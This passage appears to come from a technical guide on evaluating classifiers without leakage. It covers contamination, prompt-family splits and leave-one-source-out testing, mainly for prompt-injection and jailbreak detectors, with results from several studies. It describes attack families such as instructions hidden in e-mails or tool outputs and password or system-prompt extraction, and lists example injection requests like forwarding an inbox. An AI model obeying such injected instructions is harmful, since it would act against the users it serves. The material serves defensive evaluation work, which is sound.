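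A flat score does not show that a model is free of contamination, either. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. Rewriting questions can hide contamination as well as reduce its effect.

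### Separating memory from change

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that before-and-after scores alone cannot settle the matter. They study backtests, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. For questions from before the cut-off, write *m* for the model's measured error, *m*₀ for the error it would have made from legitimate knowledge, and *L* for the reduction due to leaked outcomes:

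*m* = *m*₀ − *L*

The test measures only *m*. With an error measure that runs from 0 to 1, every average value of *L* from 0 to 1 − *m* is consistent with the scores, and adding more questions does not narrow this range. A model legitimately knows more about the period just before its cut-off, which can produce the same pattern as memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events whose outcomes came at least 30 days after their cut-offs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions and would have failed the usual contamination check.

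Even a partial memory of an outcome can distort a model's score. Suppose that a model would give an event a 40% chance without having seen the outcome, and the event happens. Its squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If a trace of the outcome in its training data raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to certainty, the squared error drops by three quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09.

One way to detect leakage is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cut-off, because the benefit of legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop there. Another is to compare the model with a control whose training ended before any of the test events. If the first model's error rises by 0.06 across the cut-off and the control's rises by 0.04 on the same questions, the estimated leakage is 0.02. This assumes that both errors would have changed equally without leakage, and the estimate will be too high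 if the control is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested cut-offs in five models that had seemed to show it in the simple comparison. Leakage can still be present when the jump is small, partly because news takes time to enter training data.

*AssayBench* shows how hard it can be to find a good control. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.157 on the main test set to 0.111 on the 19 newest experiments, while the score of a neural predictor trained only on the benchmark's early experiments rose slightly, from 0.057 to 0.066. This suggests that Gemini had benefited from reading about the older test experiments. But a simple ranking of genes by how often they had mattered in those early experiments also dropped, from 0.133 to 0.089, and it had no pretraining in which it could have seen the test experiments. The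 content had also changed, with experiments that measure molecular outputs making up 12% of the main test set and 17 of the 19 new ones. Citation counts accounted for most of the apparent effect of publication date on Gemini's scores, which fits memorisation, since models are more likely to have read about well-known experiments. Memorisation and the change in content are both plausible causes, but 19 experiments are too few to say how much each contributed.

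## Holding out prompt families

Attackers reuse old prompts with small changes, so a time split can leave variants of one prompt in both the training and test data. A family split prevents this, but the evaluator first has to decide which prompts count as related.

### Levels of relatedness

Prompts can share an origin at several levels.

| Level | What the prompts share | Example |
|---|---|---|
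| Wording | Almost all of the text | One attack, with and without some letters replaced by digits |
| Template | Fixed text around a part that changes | Jailbreaks that all begin by asking the model to play a criminal |
| Seed question | The underlying question or request | Two jailbreaks that both ask how to forge a payslip |
| Attack type | The technique | Instructions hidden in e-mails |
| Scenario generator | The program that produced the whole situation | Office conversations from one simulation script |
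| Writer | The person or model that wrote the text | All prompts from one contractor |

The right level at which to hold out prompts depends on what a system could learn instead of the intended skill. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector for prompt injections in records of AI agents at work. Many of these records were made from the same task templates, so a detector could score well by recognising the task instead of the attack. The training, tuning and test data therefore share no task templates.

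Holding out requests does not always hold out templates, or the reverse, because any request can be combined with any template. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors on 12 attack families. In one family, the published prompts all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters added at the end. A split that held out some of these strings would have tested the detectors on the same request every time. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 new prompts that used the same attack construction but each made a different request. Holding out some of these requests would still leave the same construction on both sides of the split.

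Prompt families with different names can also be closely related. Three of the 12 families use the same technique, persuasive rewriting, and differ in which model did the rewriting. Holding out one of them would leave the other two in the training data.

### Grouping prompts

Once the evaluator knows each prompt's ancestors, a simple procedure produces the split:

1. Record each prompt's template, seed question, writer and any other known ancestor.
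2. Choose the levels that will be new in the deployment.
3. Link any two prompts that share an ancestor at a chosen level.
4. Put prompts in the same group if a chain of links connects them.
5. Take the groups from largest to smallest, and add each to the fold that has the fewest prompts so far.
6. Count the ancestors that appear on both sides, including at levels that were not chosen.

Suppose the company has these eight attack prompts.

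| Prompt | Request | Template | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forge a payslip | Actor's role | Language model |
| 2 | Forge a payslip | Poem | Volunteer A |
| 3 | Clone a bank card | Poem | Volunteer B |
| 4 | Clone a bank card | Translation exercise | Volunteer C |
| 5 | Reveal a password | Fake system notice | Language model |
| 6 | Forward the inbox | Fake system notice | Volunteer D |
| 7 | Reveal hidden instructions | E-mail footer | Language model |
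| 8 | Delete customer records | Web-page comment | Volunteer E |

If the company links prompts only by request, prompts 1 and 2 form a group, 3 and 4 form another, and the rest stay single. It could then train on 2 and test on 3, although both use the poem template. If it links prompts by request or template, the template shared by 2 and 3 merges the two pairs into one group of four. Prompts 1 and 4 are now in the same group, although they share neither a request nor a template, because 1 is linked to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4. The groups are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7} and {8}, which divide evenly into two folds of four.

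Linking prompts by writer as well can merge most of them into one group. The language model wrote prompts 1, 5 and 7, which joins three of the four groups into a group of seven prompts and leaves prompt 8 on its own. The only possible split then has a single prompt on one side. In a real dataset, one popular template or one contractor who writes many prompts can link thousands of prompts in the same way.

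The company can work around this by choosing the test prompts first and discarding any others related to them. To test on the language model's prompts (1, 5 and 7), it would discard prompt 2, which shares a request with 1, and prompt 6, which shares a template with 5. It could then train on 3, 4 and 8, which share no request, template or writer with the test set. The company loses two prompts but avoids the long chains. If every prompt came from one ancestor, however, no split can test the system on prompts from a different ancestor, so the company needs data from elsewhere.

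Benign prompts also need to be split by family. If the company groups the attacks by family but splits the benign prompts at random, it will measure its detection rate on new families but its false-positive rate on familiar ones.

### Splits that missed a level

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) reports a family split that failed completely. The project aimed to build a classifier that rates how urgently a patient needs care, based on the patient's message in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda. For the first dataset, a program generated a million messages in four languages by combining 184 symptom phrases with openings, times of onset and closing lines.

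The file describing the split correctly reported zero family overlap and zero exact text overlap. It also recorded that all 114,321 evaluation messages used a symptom phrase that appeared in training. The phrase indicated the urgency label, so a model could score well by remembering which label went with each phrase. The project team looked only at the two zeros, although the phrase overlap had been in the file from the start.

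A second version of the dataset held out groups of phrases. The program linked two phrases if one contained the other, or contained all its parts in the same order. This rule missed many related pairs, because the dataset often has one phrase for a patient's own account of a condition and another for a relative's. According to a count that Bayizere marks as not reproducible, 60 of 61 such pairs fell into separate groups.

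Comparing the texts more loosely would not have solved this. The two phrases for a fever with a rash begin differently and have a word overlap of 0.40, below the project's near-duplicate threshold of 0.85. The program could group them only by using the authors' record of which phrases described the same condition. Text similarity can find some related prompts, but it can't show that none are left, so evaluators need to record each prompt's origin when they create the data.

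A benchmark can also separate only some of its parts. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark for tools that detect false references, such as those that language models invent. Many of its false entries are real references with a changed author, title or venue. No false entry in the public development set comes from a genuine entry in the public test set, or vice versa, but two papers appear in altered form in both.

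The other two sets are less separate from the public data. In the hidden test set, 109 of the 244 false entries are altered citations of papers whose genuine entries are in the public data. In the stress test, the figure is 68 of 121, or 109 of 121 if the hidden set also counts as seen. Kim and colleagues state that these sets measure performance on new alterations of partly seen papers, not on unseen papers. Keeping the hidden entries secret does not change this, because a tool tuned on the public data may have learned the correct details of those papers. The sets could still be a fair test of a checker that will be used on the same well-known papers.

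### How many families the test contains

Grouping also shows that a large test set may hold little independent evidence. After the project set aside some groups for choosing between versions, the second KinyaMed dataset had 17,942 evaluation messages made from nine sentences. Half of the messages came from a single sentence. For an accuracy of 80%, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points if all the messages were independent. If the model gets all the messages from a sentence right or all of them wrong, and each sentence counts equally, the standard error is about 13 points. Bayizere's evaluation program counts sentences instead of messages, and it withheld all results for this set.

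Most cases lie between these extremes, and a standard formula covers them. If a test has *m* prompts from each family, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family, the usual standard error should be multiplied by

√(1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0, related prompts are as informative as unrelated ones. With *ρ* = 1, each family counts as one prompt.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked this formula on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school maths questions into templates and generates many versions of each. For one small maths model, *ρ* was about 0.74, so with ten versions of each template, the standard error should be 2.8 times as large as for the same number of independent problems. One hundred problems from ten templates therefore give about as much information as 13 independent problems. In repeated draws, the score's standard deviation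 was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten, a ratio of about 3.4. This is larger than 2.8 because 100 templates are a large share of those available, so draws of that size differ less from one another than the formula assumes.

Qiu wanted to know whether a small pilot could predict this loss of precision before a full evaluation, so the pilot and the held-out data had to be separate. The benchmark has 250 templates at three levels of difficulty, all derived from the same 100 questions. Qiu first split the templates within each level, so each template was in either the pilot or the held-out pool. But the pilot covered roughly 35 questions, and across 20 such splits, 28 to 37 of its questions also appeared in the held-out pool, as templates of a different difficulty. Qiu then split the data again by original question.

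The table compares the two splits. Pass@1 is the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, and pass@16 is the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. Coverage is the fraction of 95% intervals, widened using the pilot's *ρ*, that contained the true score, so it should be 0.95.

| Measure | Split within difficulty level | Split by original question |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot questions also in held-out pool | 28–37 | 0 |
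| *ρ* for pass@1 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| *ρ* for pass@16 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Pass@16 coverage, 20 templates | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Pass@16 coverage, 10 templates | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The overlap made almost no difference for pass@1. For pass@16, the first split made the method look somewhat better, but Qiu cautions that leakage may not explain all of the change. The second pilot had the same number of templates but only 15 distinct questions. When Qiu enlarged it to 24 questions, still with no overlap, *ρ* returned to 0.42 and coverage rose to 0.88 and 0.82, slightly above the figures from the first split. The smaller number of questions could therefore account for the whole difference. Qiu still advises splitting by seed question whenever a benchmark consists of altered versions of seed items, and this has little downside if the pilot has enough seed questions.

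### When the attack type is what will be new

A family split is the right test when a deployment will bring new kinds of prompt from otherwise familiar sources. In web security, for example, attackers may discover a new type of attack and use it on sites that a detector already protects. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) studied fast detectors that screen web requests and escalate suspicious ones for slower examination. They held out each of seven attack families in turn from both the training data and the data used to adjust the detectors' probabilities and set their thresholds.

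Kisielewicz and colleagues first had to remove a shortcut from the data. Every attack originally arrived in the same form of request, so a classifier could separate attacks from normal traffic with an AUC of 1.000 without using the attack itself. After the team inserted each attack into a real browsing request, the same classifier's AUC fell to 0.496, about chance.

The largest losses were on path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file path to reach files that a website should not serve. The table shows the share of these attacks that three trained detectors escalated, with thresholds set to escalate 5% of normal traffic. Both columns use the same attacks.

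| Detector | Family in training | Family held out |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a fine-tuned language model | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| Laya, a fine-tuned decision model | 99.3% | 31.1% |
| Model based on short character sequences | 97.3% | 2.1% |

Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times with path traversal held out. The runs differed only in the random seed or in small variations caused by the hardware. The ten versions escalated between 50% and 81% of the held-out attacks, but all of them escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from known families. A test on known families would therefore not have revealed the weakness on held-out attacks or helped to choose between versions.

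How much performance drops when a family is held out also varies by family. On four of the seven families, ModernBERT came within two points of Jev, a commercial model that escalated at least 97.6% of every family. An average over families would partly hide the failure on path traversal, so evaluators should report each family separately. Jev's result is weaker evidence about new attacks, because its undisclosed training data may include these public families.

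The formula for mixing known and new sources also applies to prompt families. Suppose ModernBERT misses 0.2% of attacks from known families and 44.6% from new ones, as it did for path traversal. If a tenth of attacks come from new families, it will miss 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 44.6% = 4.6% of all attacks. If attackers use only known families, the family split will make the detector look far worse than it is.

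Holding out a prompt family sometimes barely reduces measured performance. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. With each of four attack families held out in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of attacks and raised no false alarms. It may have learned something common to all such attacks, or the four families may share an incidental feature of how researchers produced them. The results don't show which explanation is right. The experiment also split the benign prompts without holding out their sources, so AdvGuard may still raise false alarms on a new customer's prompts.

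### What a clean family split still shares

A family split divides prompts that someone has already collected. The same people or programs usually chose the prompts on both sides of the split, stored them in the same format and labelled them by the same rule.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, keeps everything derived from one seed prompt on the same side of the split. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on the held-out data but flagged about a third of benign prompts from outside public collections. Adding difficult benign examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples that Shire and Kim had curated, but left many on the outside prompts. No threshold allowed any detector they trained to keep its F1 score at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or fewer of the outside prompts.

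Shire and Kim found that text structured like an injection was the main cause of false alarms, and that the source of a prompt had a smaller, separate effect. They had selected outside prompts on security-related subjects, which are harder than ordinary traffic, so the false-positive rate of a third on those prompts does not estimate the rate in use.

A similar gap appears outside security. In *READER*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 100 language models had written a set of responses. They kept all responses to a given prompt in the same fold, so every test prompt was new. Given 100 responses, the classifier was right 96.2% of the time on new prompts from the same collection, which mostly concerned software work. On a separately built set of maths prompts, it was right 33.0% of the time, still far above the 1% expected by chance. The maths set differed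 in both subject and origin, so the drop combines both effects.

Even a test on new attacks can overstate generalisation if they share a format with the training attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues also trained detectors partly on a security scanner's attacks for vulnerabilities from 2015 to 2024, then tested them on its attacks for vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026. When they replaced the attack in 62 of the newer requests with a harmless value, such as an ordinary search term, the detectors still escalated at least half of them, so they had partly learned what the scanner's requests look like. Testing safety training only on chat prompts has the same weakness, because even a new kind of harmful request arrives as a chat message.

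Families also share a labelling rule. HALLMARK counts a real paper cited with the wrong venue as a false reference, but Kim and colleagues point out that conferences have not agreed on this. When Kim and colleagues rescored these errors under a different definition, a different tool ranked first. Holding out a type of error would not reveal the disagreement, because the same definition would apply to the training and test data. In KinyaMed, one person assigned every urgency label and no clinician checked them, so even a perfect score on new phrases would only show that the system agreed with that person.

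An evaluator has to hold out whole datasets to see how much these shared features matter. Fomin did this when comparing held-out attack categories with held-out datasets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which standard splits gave an AUC several points higher than holding out whole datasets.

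## Holding out whole sources

Leave-one-source-out, which holds out each dataset, customer or site in turn, takes six steps:

1. Decide what counts as one source. Collections with a common origin belong together. Fomin, for instance, merged two sets of attempts to extract a password from a model, Gandalf and Mosscap, because both give the model the same instructions.
2. Remove duplicates within and across sources.
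3. Set one source aside.
4. Choose features, settings and the alarm threshold using only the remaining sources.
5. Train on the remaining sources with those choices, and score the held-out source once.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every source, and report each score as well as the average.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong, because the held-out scores are usually on the developer's screen while the choices are still open.

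### Tuning without the held-out source

The field of domain generalisation studies how to train models to handle kinds of data absent from their training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three ways to choose between versions of such a model. Suppose the detector company has set aside the hospital, leaving the bank, the shop and the software firm.

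- It can reserve some prompts from each of the three remaining customers and pick the version that does best on them.
- It can run a second leave-one-source-out among the three, training each version on two customers and scoring it on the third, and pick the version with the best average.
- It can pick the version that does best on labelled prompts from the hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this "oracle" selection.

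Oracle selection uses information that the company will not have when it sells to the law firm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow it only if its results are reported separately, with at most 20 evaluations on the test source for each algorithm. They note that the result can be too high because the test source influenced the choice, or too low because the limit reduces the number of settings tried.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared 14 algorithms on seven benchmarks using DomainBed, a software testbed that runs every method under the same selection rules. After careful tuning, ordinary training, which pools all the sources and minimises the average error, did better on average than the best published results. No algorithm in the testbed beat it by more than one point. Some of the gains that earlier papers credited to new algorithms may therefore have come from differences in tuning.

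Researchers agree more on avoiding the oracle than on what should replace it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the first option above, reserving data from the training sources, but questions whether this is the best guide, because scores on known and new sources often diverge. *Finding Lost Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model simple, should be stronger when the model has to work on future sources. If so, a model chosen for its score on known sources tends to be too complex for new ones.

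The second option fits the law-firm claim better but takes more compute. With four customers and ten candidate settings, the company would train 4 × (10 × 3 + 1) = 124 models, compared with 40 under the first option. Training 124 linear probes takes little compute, but fine-tuning 124 large models takes a lot.

### Fomin's study of prompt-attack detectors

Fomin took leave-one-source-out evaluation from this research, which includes DomainBed and the later WILDS benchmarks, and applied it to prompt-attack detection, treating each public dataset as a source. The collection has 18 datasets (17 after two were merged) and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. The main detector is a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message.

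This probe's AUC was 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets for six of the datasets. With whole datasets held out, it was 0.912. The probe therefore ranked an attack below a benign prompt in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs under cross-validation, and in about 88 of every 1,000 with datasets held out.

Probes on three other models showed the same pattern. Holding out whole datasets lowered the AUC from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 on Qwen-3.5-4B and from 0.998 to 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B. A much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, reached 0.910 with datasets held out, so size alone did not help.

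The table shows the accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B probe on each dataset at an alarm threshold of 0.5. The last column shows accuracy on the dataset's official test set when the rest of that dataset was in the training data.

| Dataset | Contents | Prompts | Attacks | Dataset held out | Dataset in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in e-mails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% | 63.1% | |
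| Deepset | Mixed injections | 546 | 37% | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections | 10,000 | 50% | 69.1% | 94.5% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role play | 5,000 | 40% | 77.8% | 95.8% |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation | 8,236 | 30% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks | 2,210 | 91% | 78.6% | |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 520 | 100% | 90.8% | |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 400 | 100% | 42.8% | |
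| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in tool outputs | 1,054 | 100% | 98.9% | |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in e-mails | 9,998 | 100% | 71.4% | |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 10,114 | 100% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 1,034 | 100% | 55.8% | |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 9,924 | 0% | 92.4% | |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 10,000 | 0% | 99.6% | |
| Enron | Business e-mails | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% | 99.2% |
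| OpenOrca | Ordinary instructions | 9,997 | 0% | 98.0% | |
| SoftAge | Prompt-writing tasks | 1,001 | 0% | 95.1% | |

The six gaps range from 1.2 points on SafeGuard to 25.4 on Jayavibhav. For a customer, such a gap could mean many more flagged e-mails. The probe flagged 0.8% of Enron e-mails when it had trained on others from that dataset, but 17.4% when it had trained on none. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

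A good result on one model did not carry over to others either. With the InjecAgent dataset held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Cross-validation did not reveal this difference, since both probes had AUCs above 0.99.

Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and published the study at an ICLR 2026 workshop, where review is usually lighter than for the main conference. A vendor may benefit from evidence that existing detectors are weak, but the study's own probe also shows the falls described here, and Fomin released the code.

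Two details of the method probably make the measured drops slightly too small. For the per-model comparison, Fomin chose the layer whose activations to use based on accuracy on the held-out datasets, which is a mild form of oracle selection. This hardly matters on Llama-3.1-8B, where the reported layer scored 81.8% overall and the best layer scored 82.3%. Fomin also left in benign prompts that appear in more than one dataset, and removing the duplicates would probably lower the held-out scores on benign datasets.

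### Can the detector ignore the dataset?

Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once and each ideally stands for one concept. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. With the raw activations instead, it was right 89.1% of the time.

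This shows that the information is available but not that the attack detector uses it. Fomin therefore measured how much each feature's weight in the detector depends on particular datasets. Write *w* for the weight of a feature when the detector trains on everything, and *w*(−*i*) for its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The retention of the feature is the lowest ratio over all datasets:

retention = min over *i* of *w*(−*i*) / *w*

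A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A retention near 0 means the weight came mostly from one dataset, and a negative value means the weight changed sign. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts (28%). Eight of these were active about as often on attacks as on benign prompts. The other six were at least 1.5 times as active on attacks, so they would have passed a simple check for useful features. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out. On Gemma-3-27B, 44% of the top features were shortcuts. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, they range from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

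Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the detector's average AUC by only 0.1 points because other features took their place, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the fall in performance. Retention is more useful as evidence that a detector's weights depend on its sources than as an explanation of its errors.

Fomin also tried seven ways to make the detector less dependent on its sources. Four reweighted the training prompts to balance datasets, attack categories or the two classes, and none of these improved the overall held-out score. Training the detector so that a second classifier could not tell the datasets apart added 0.4 points, but the effects on individual datasets varied widely between runs. Switching off the shortcut features on Gemma added 0.7 points.

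In the seventh attempt, Fomin removed from the activations the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, and the held-out score fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points on average, so some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks. The effect of removing the identifying directions ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail to a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin did not tune the seven methods exhaustively, but their small gains are in line with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point.

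### Held-out categories and held-out datasets

Fomin also compared holding out one dataset with holding out every dataset in a category, such as all the jailbreak collections. The category split is stricter than the family splits described earlier because it removes the category's datasets as well as its attack type. It lowered overall accuracy by a further 2.6 points and AUC by 2.8.

| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
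|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Nearly all of the extra loss on attacks is in harmful requests. AdvBench and HarmBench have similar activations in the model, so when only one is held out, training on the other still helps the detector recognise it. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, removing the related datasets made almost no difference, although accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points. The indirect-injection figure with one dataset held out is 62.3% here but 66.7% in the study's main comparison of detectors, so differences of a point or two in this table are weak evidence.

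Accuracy varies widely between datasets in the same category. With one dataset held out at a time, the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. The law firm would learn little from an average for "harmful requests" about which of the two its own traffic will resemble.

Fomin argues from this that single datasets are the more useful unit to hold out. That is reasonable when a new customer will bring new formats but familiar kinds of attack. If the kinds of attack will also be new, the category split is closer to the deployment, and the 44.6% on harmful requests is more relevant.

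### How much of the fall is lost ranking?

Unlike the accuracies in the large table, the fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 has the weakness of comparing scores from differently trained classifiers. Eleven of the 17 held-out datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so they have no AUC of their own. Fomin calculated one AUC from the pooled scores of all 17, although each dataset had a different classifier.

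Pooling scores from different classifiers can lower the AUC even when each classifier ranks its own customer's messages perfectly. Suppose one classifier gives the bank's attack a score of 0.4 and its benign message 0.1, while another gives the shop's attack 0.9 and its benign message 0.6. Each classifier has an AUC of 1. When the scores are pooled, each attack is compared with each benign message, and one of the four pairs is in the wrong order because the bank's attack (0.4) scores below the shop's benign message (0.6). The pooled AUC is therefore 0.75.

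Medical statisticians have known of this problem for some time. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* explains that pooling scores from different folds assumes the scores are comparable, which they are not when class proportions differ between training sets. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, prove that holding out single items always creates such a difference. If the held-out item is positive, the remaining data have a slightly smaller share of positives, and a model whose predictions are pulled towards the average training label will give that item a slightly lower score. Their logistic regressions averaged an AUC of 0.23 on random data, where a fair AUC is 0.5.

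Holding out a dataset with only one class shifts the class proportions much further. Attacks make up 47% of Fomin's training data overall, but 41% when Mosscap is held out and 52% when Enron is. Without a correction, this would lower scores on Mosscap's attacks and raise them on Enron's benign e-mails. But Fomin's logistic regression weights the two classes equally in training, which should remove most of this effect. Austin and colleagues get the same balance by dropping items of the opposite class.

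Scores can still shift between datasets for other reasons, and the best threshold varied widely from one held-out dataset to another. Part of this shift would also cause false alarms after deployment, as in the earlier example of legal language raising every score. Any shift that exists only because 17 classifiers produced the scores would not cause false alarms, since the company will ship only one classifier.

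The datasets with both attacks and benign prompts allow a better test, because one classifier scores all the prompts in each. When each of the six was held out in turn, AUC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. The detector had trouble ranking BIPIA's attacks above its benign prompts, whatever the threshold. Fomin gives no matching AUCs for cross-validation within each dataset, so the exact drop in AUC is unknown.

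In the study, the gap between cross-validation and held-out accuracy averages 12.5 points without BIPIA. For the four mixed datasets with official test sets, it averages 14.9 points when weighted by number of prompts, so single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap. But a shift in scores can also lower accuracy at a fixed threshold, so these gaps alone don't prove that ranking got worse. The best evidence against a mere shift is Jayavibhav, which had the largest gap and where the best possible threshold would have improved F1 by less than a point.

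Fomin reports an average gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but this figure cannot be for the main probe. When BIPIA was held out, that probe was right on 63.1% of it, so the gap there is at most 36.9 points, and averaging 36.9 with 12.5 cannot give 41.1. The figure may come from another version of the detector, so it is safer to leave it out.

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used a different design and found smaller falls in AUC. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, they trained several detectors on 18 datasets and tested them on nine others, after removing duplicates within and across datasets. Each detector was trained once, so its AUC does not mix scores from different classifiers.

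| Detector | AUC, known datasets | AUC, new datasets | F1, known datasets | F1, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on single words | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.762 | 0.565 |
| BERT | 0.994 | 0.945 | 0.943 | 0.578 |
| DeBERTa | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.672 |
| GPT-2 | 0.994 | 0.969 | 0.916 | 0.720 |

AUC fell by 2.0 to 4.9 points, compared with 8.0 to 16.5 in Fomin's study. Pooling may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different detectors and datasets, and Zizzo and colleagues had only 376 attacks in their new datasets.

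The larger falls in F1 also need careful interpretation, because attacks made up 16% of the known test data but only 3.5% of the new data. From the reported figures, DeBERTa's detection rate fell from 96.3% to 91.0%, and its false-positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%. If attacks had still made up 16% of the test data, the new rates would have given an F1 of about 0.88 instead of 0.672, so most of the fall in F1 comes from the smaller share of attacks. But the sevenfold rise in the false-positive rate is still a serious problem for a customer, and it is not visible in the AUC of 0.976.

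Together, the two studies make it very likely that ordinary splits overstate how well these detectors work on new datasets, but they do not justify deducting a fixed number of points, such as 8.

An evaluator can avoid the pooling problem by calculating AUC within each held-out source and averaging the results. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that this removes the downward bias, although the average is unstable with small datasets and each fold must contain both classes. For sources with only one class, the evaluator can choose a threshold beforehand and report the detection rate if the source contains only attacks, or the false-positive rate if it contains only benign prompts.

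If the bank has forwarded only attacks and the shop only ordinary messages, the company could also hold out both customers together and score their messages with one classifier. The AUC would still reflect differences between the bank and the shop as well as differences between attacks and ordinary messages. Labelling some of the bank's ordinary messages would be better.

Pooled AUC is also a poor basis for tuning. Austin and colleagues found that the bias can favour weaker regularisation, whereas *Finding Lost Domain Generalization* recommends stronger regularisation for new sources.

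### Labels found in only one source

Holding out a source can remove a label from the training data. Lee and Benes (2026), in *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets*, had to deal with this in FOR-species20K, a benchmark for recognising tree species from laser scans. It combines 25 datasets covering 33 species, but 18 of the species occur in only one dataset. A model trained without examples of a species can't identify it, so it would score zero on that species however well it generalised to new forests and scanners.

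The official split is random and puts every dataset in both training and test data. Lee and Benes's model reached 85.0% on it, the best score at the time. Some datasets make the task trivial. One contains 1,958 trees of a single species, so a model can classify them correctly just by recognising the dataset. A simple classifier given only the model's species probabilities for a tree could identify the tree's dataset 69% of the time, compared with 19% for always guessing the largest dataset.

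Lee and Benes therefore held out combinations of dataset and species. They divided the 25 datasets into five groups. For each group in turn, they took the trees whose species also occurred outside the group, removed them from training, and tested the model on them. Species found only in that group stayed in training and did not count towards the score. For the main result, they also required at least 50 remaining training trees of the same species, scanned with the same type of equipment, and at least 20 test trees. This left 5,566 trees from eight species.

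On these trees, accuracy was 95% under the random split and 60% when training excluded all trees of the same species from the same dataset. Two common conifers make up 90% of the trees, and weighting each species equally lowers the figures to 82% and 36%. Accuracy fell from 96% to 69% for Scots pine and from 91% to 25% for silver birch.

The model also had fewer training trees in the second case, so Lee and Benes ran a control on one of the five groups. They removed the same number of trees of each species and scanner type, but chose them at random instead of by dataset. Accuracy was 94%, against 45% when they removed whole sources, so the loss came from which trees were missing rather than from the smaller training set.

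Some species from the held-out dataset remained in training. The model could have learned from them that this dataset contains only those species, which would make the test harder than a new forest would be. When Lee and Benes retrained without any trees from the held-out dataset, the drop shrank from 42 to 37 points, so this effect was small. They also chose which saved version of each model to use by its score on the held-out trees, which makes the 60% somewhat optimistic, by an amount that is harder to estimate.

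The drop was smaller on PureForest, a set of aerial scans from one French national programme. Accuracy fell from 94% to 81% when whole forests were held out, and by about 9 points among species with plenty of remaining training data. Models transfer more easily between sources that share equipment and procedures, so holding out one of those sources is a weaker test of how a model will perform on a source that shares neither.

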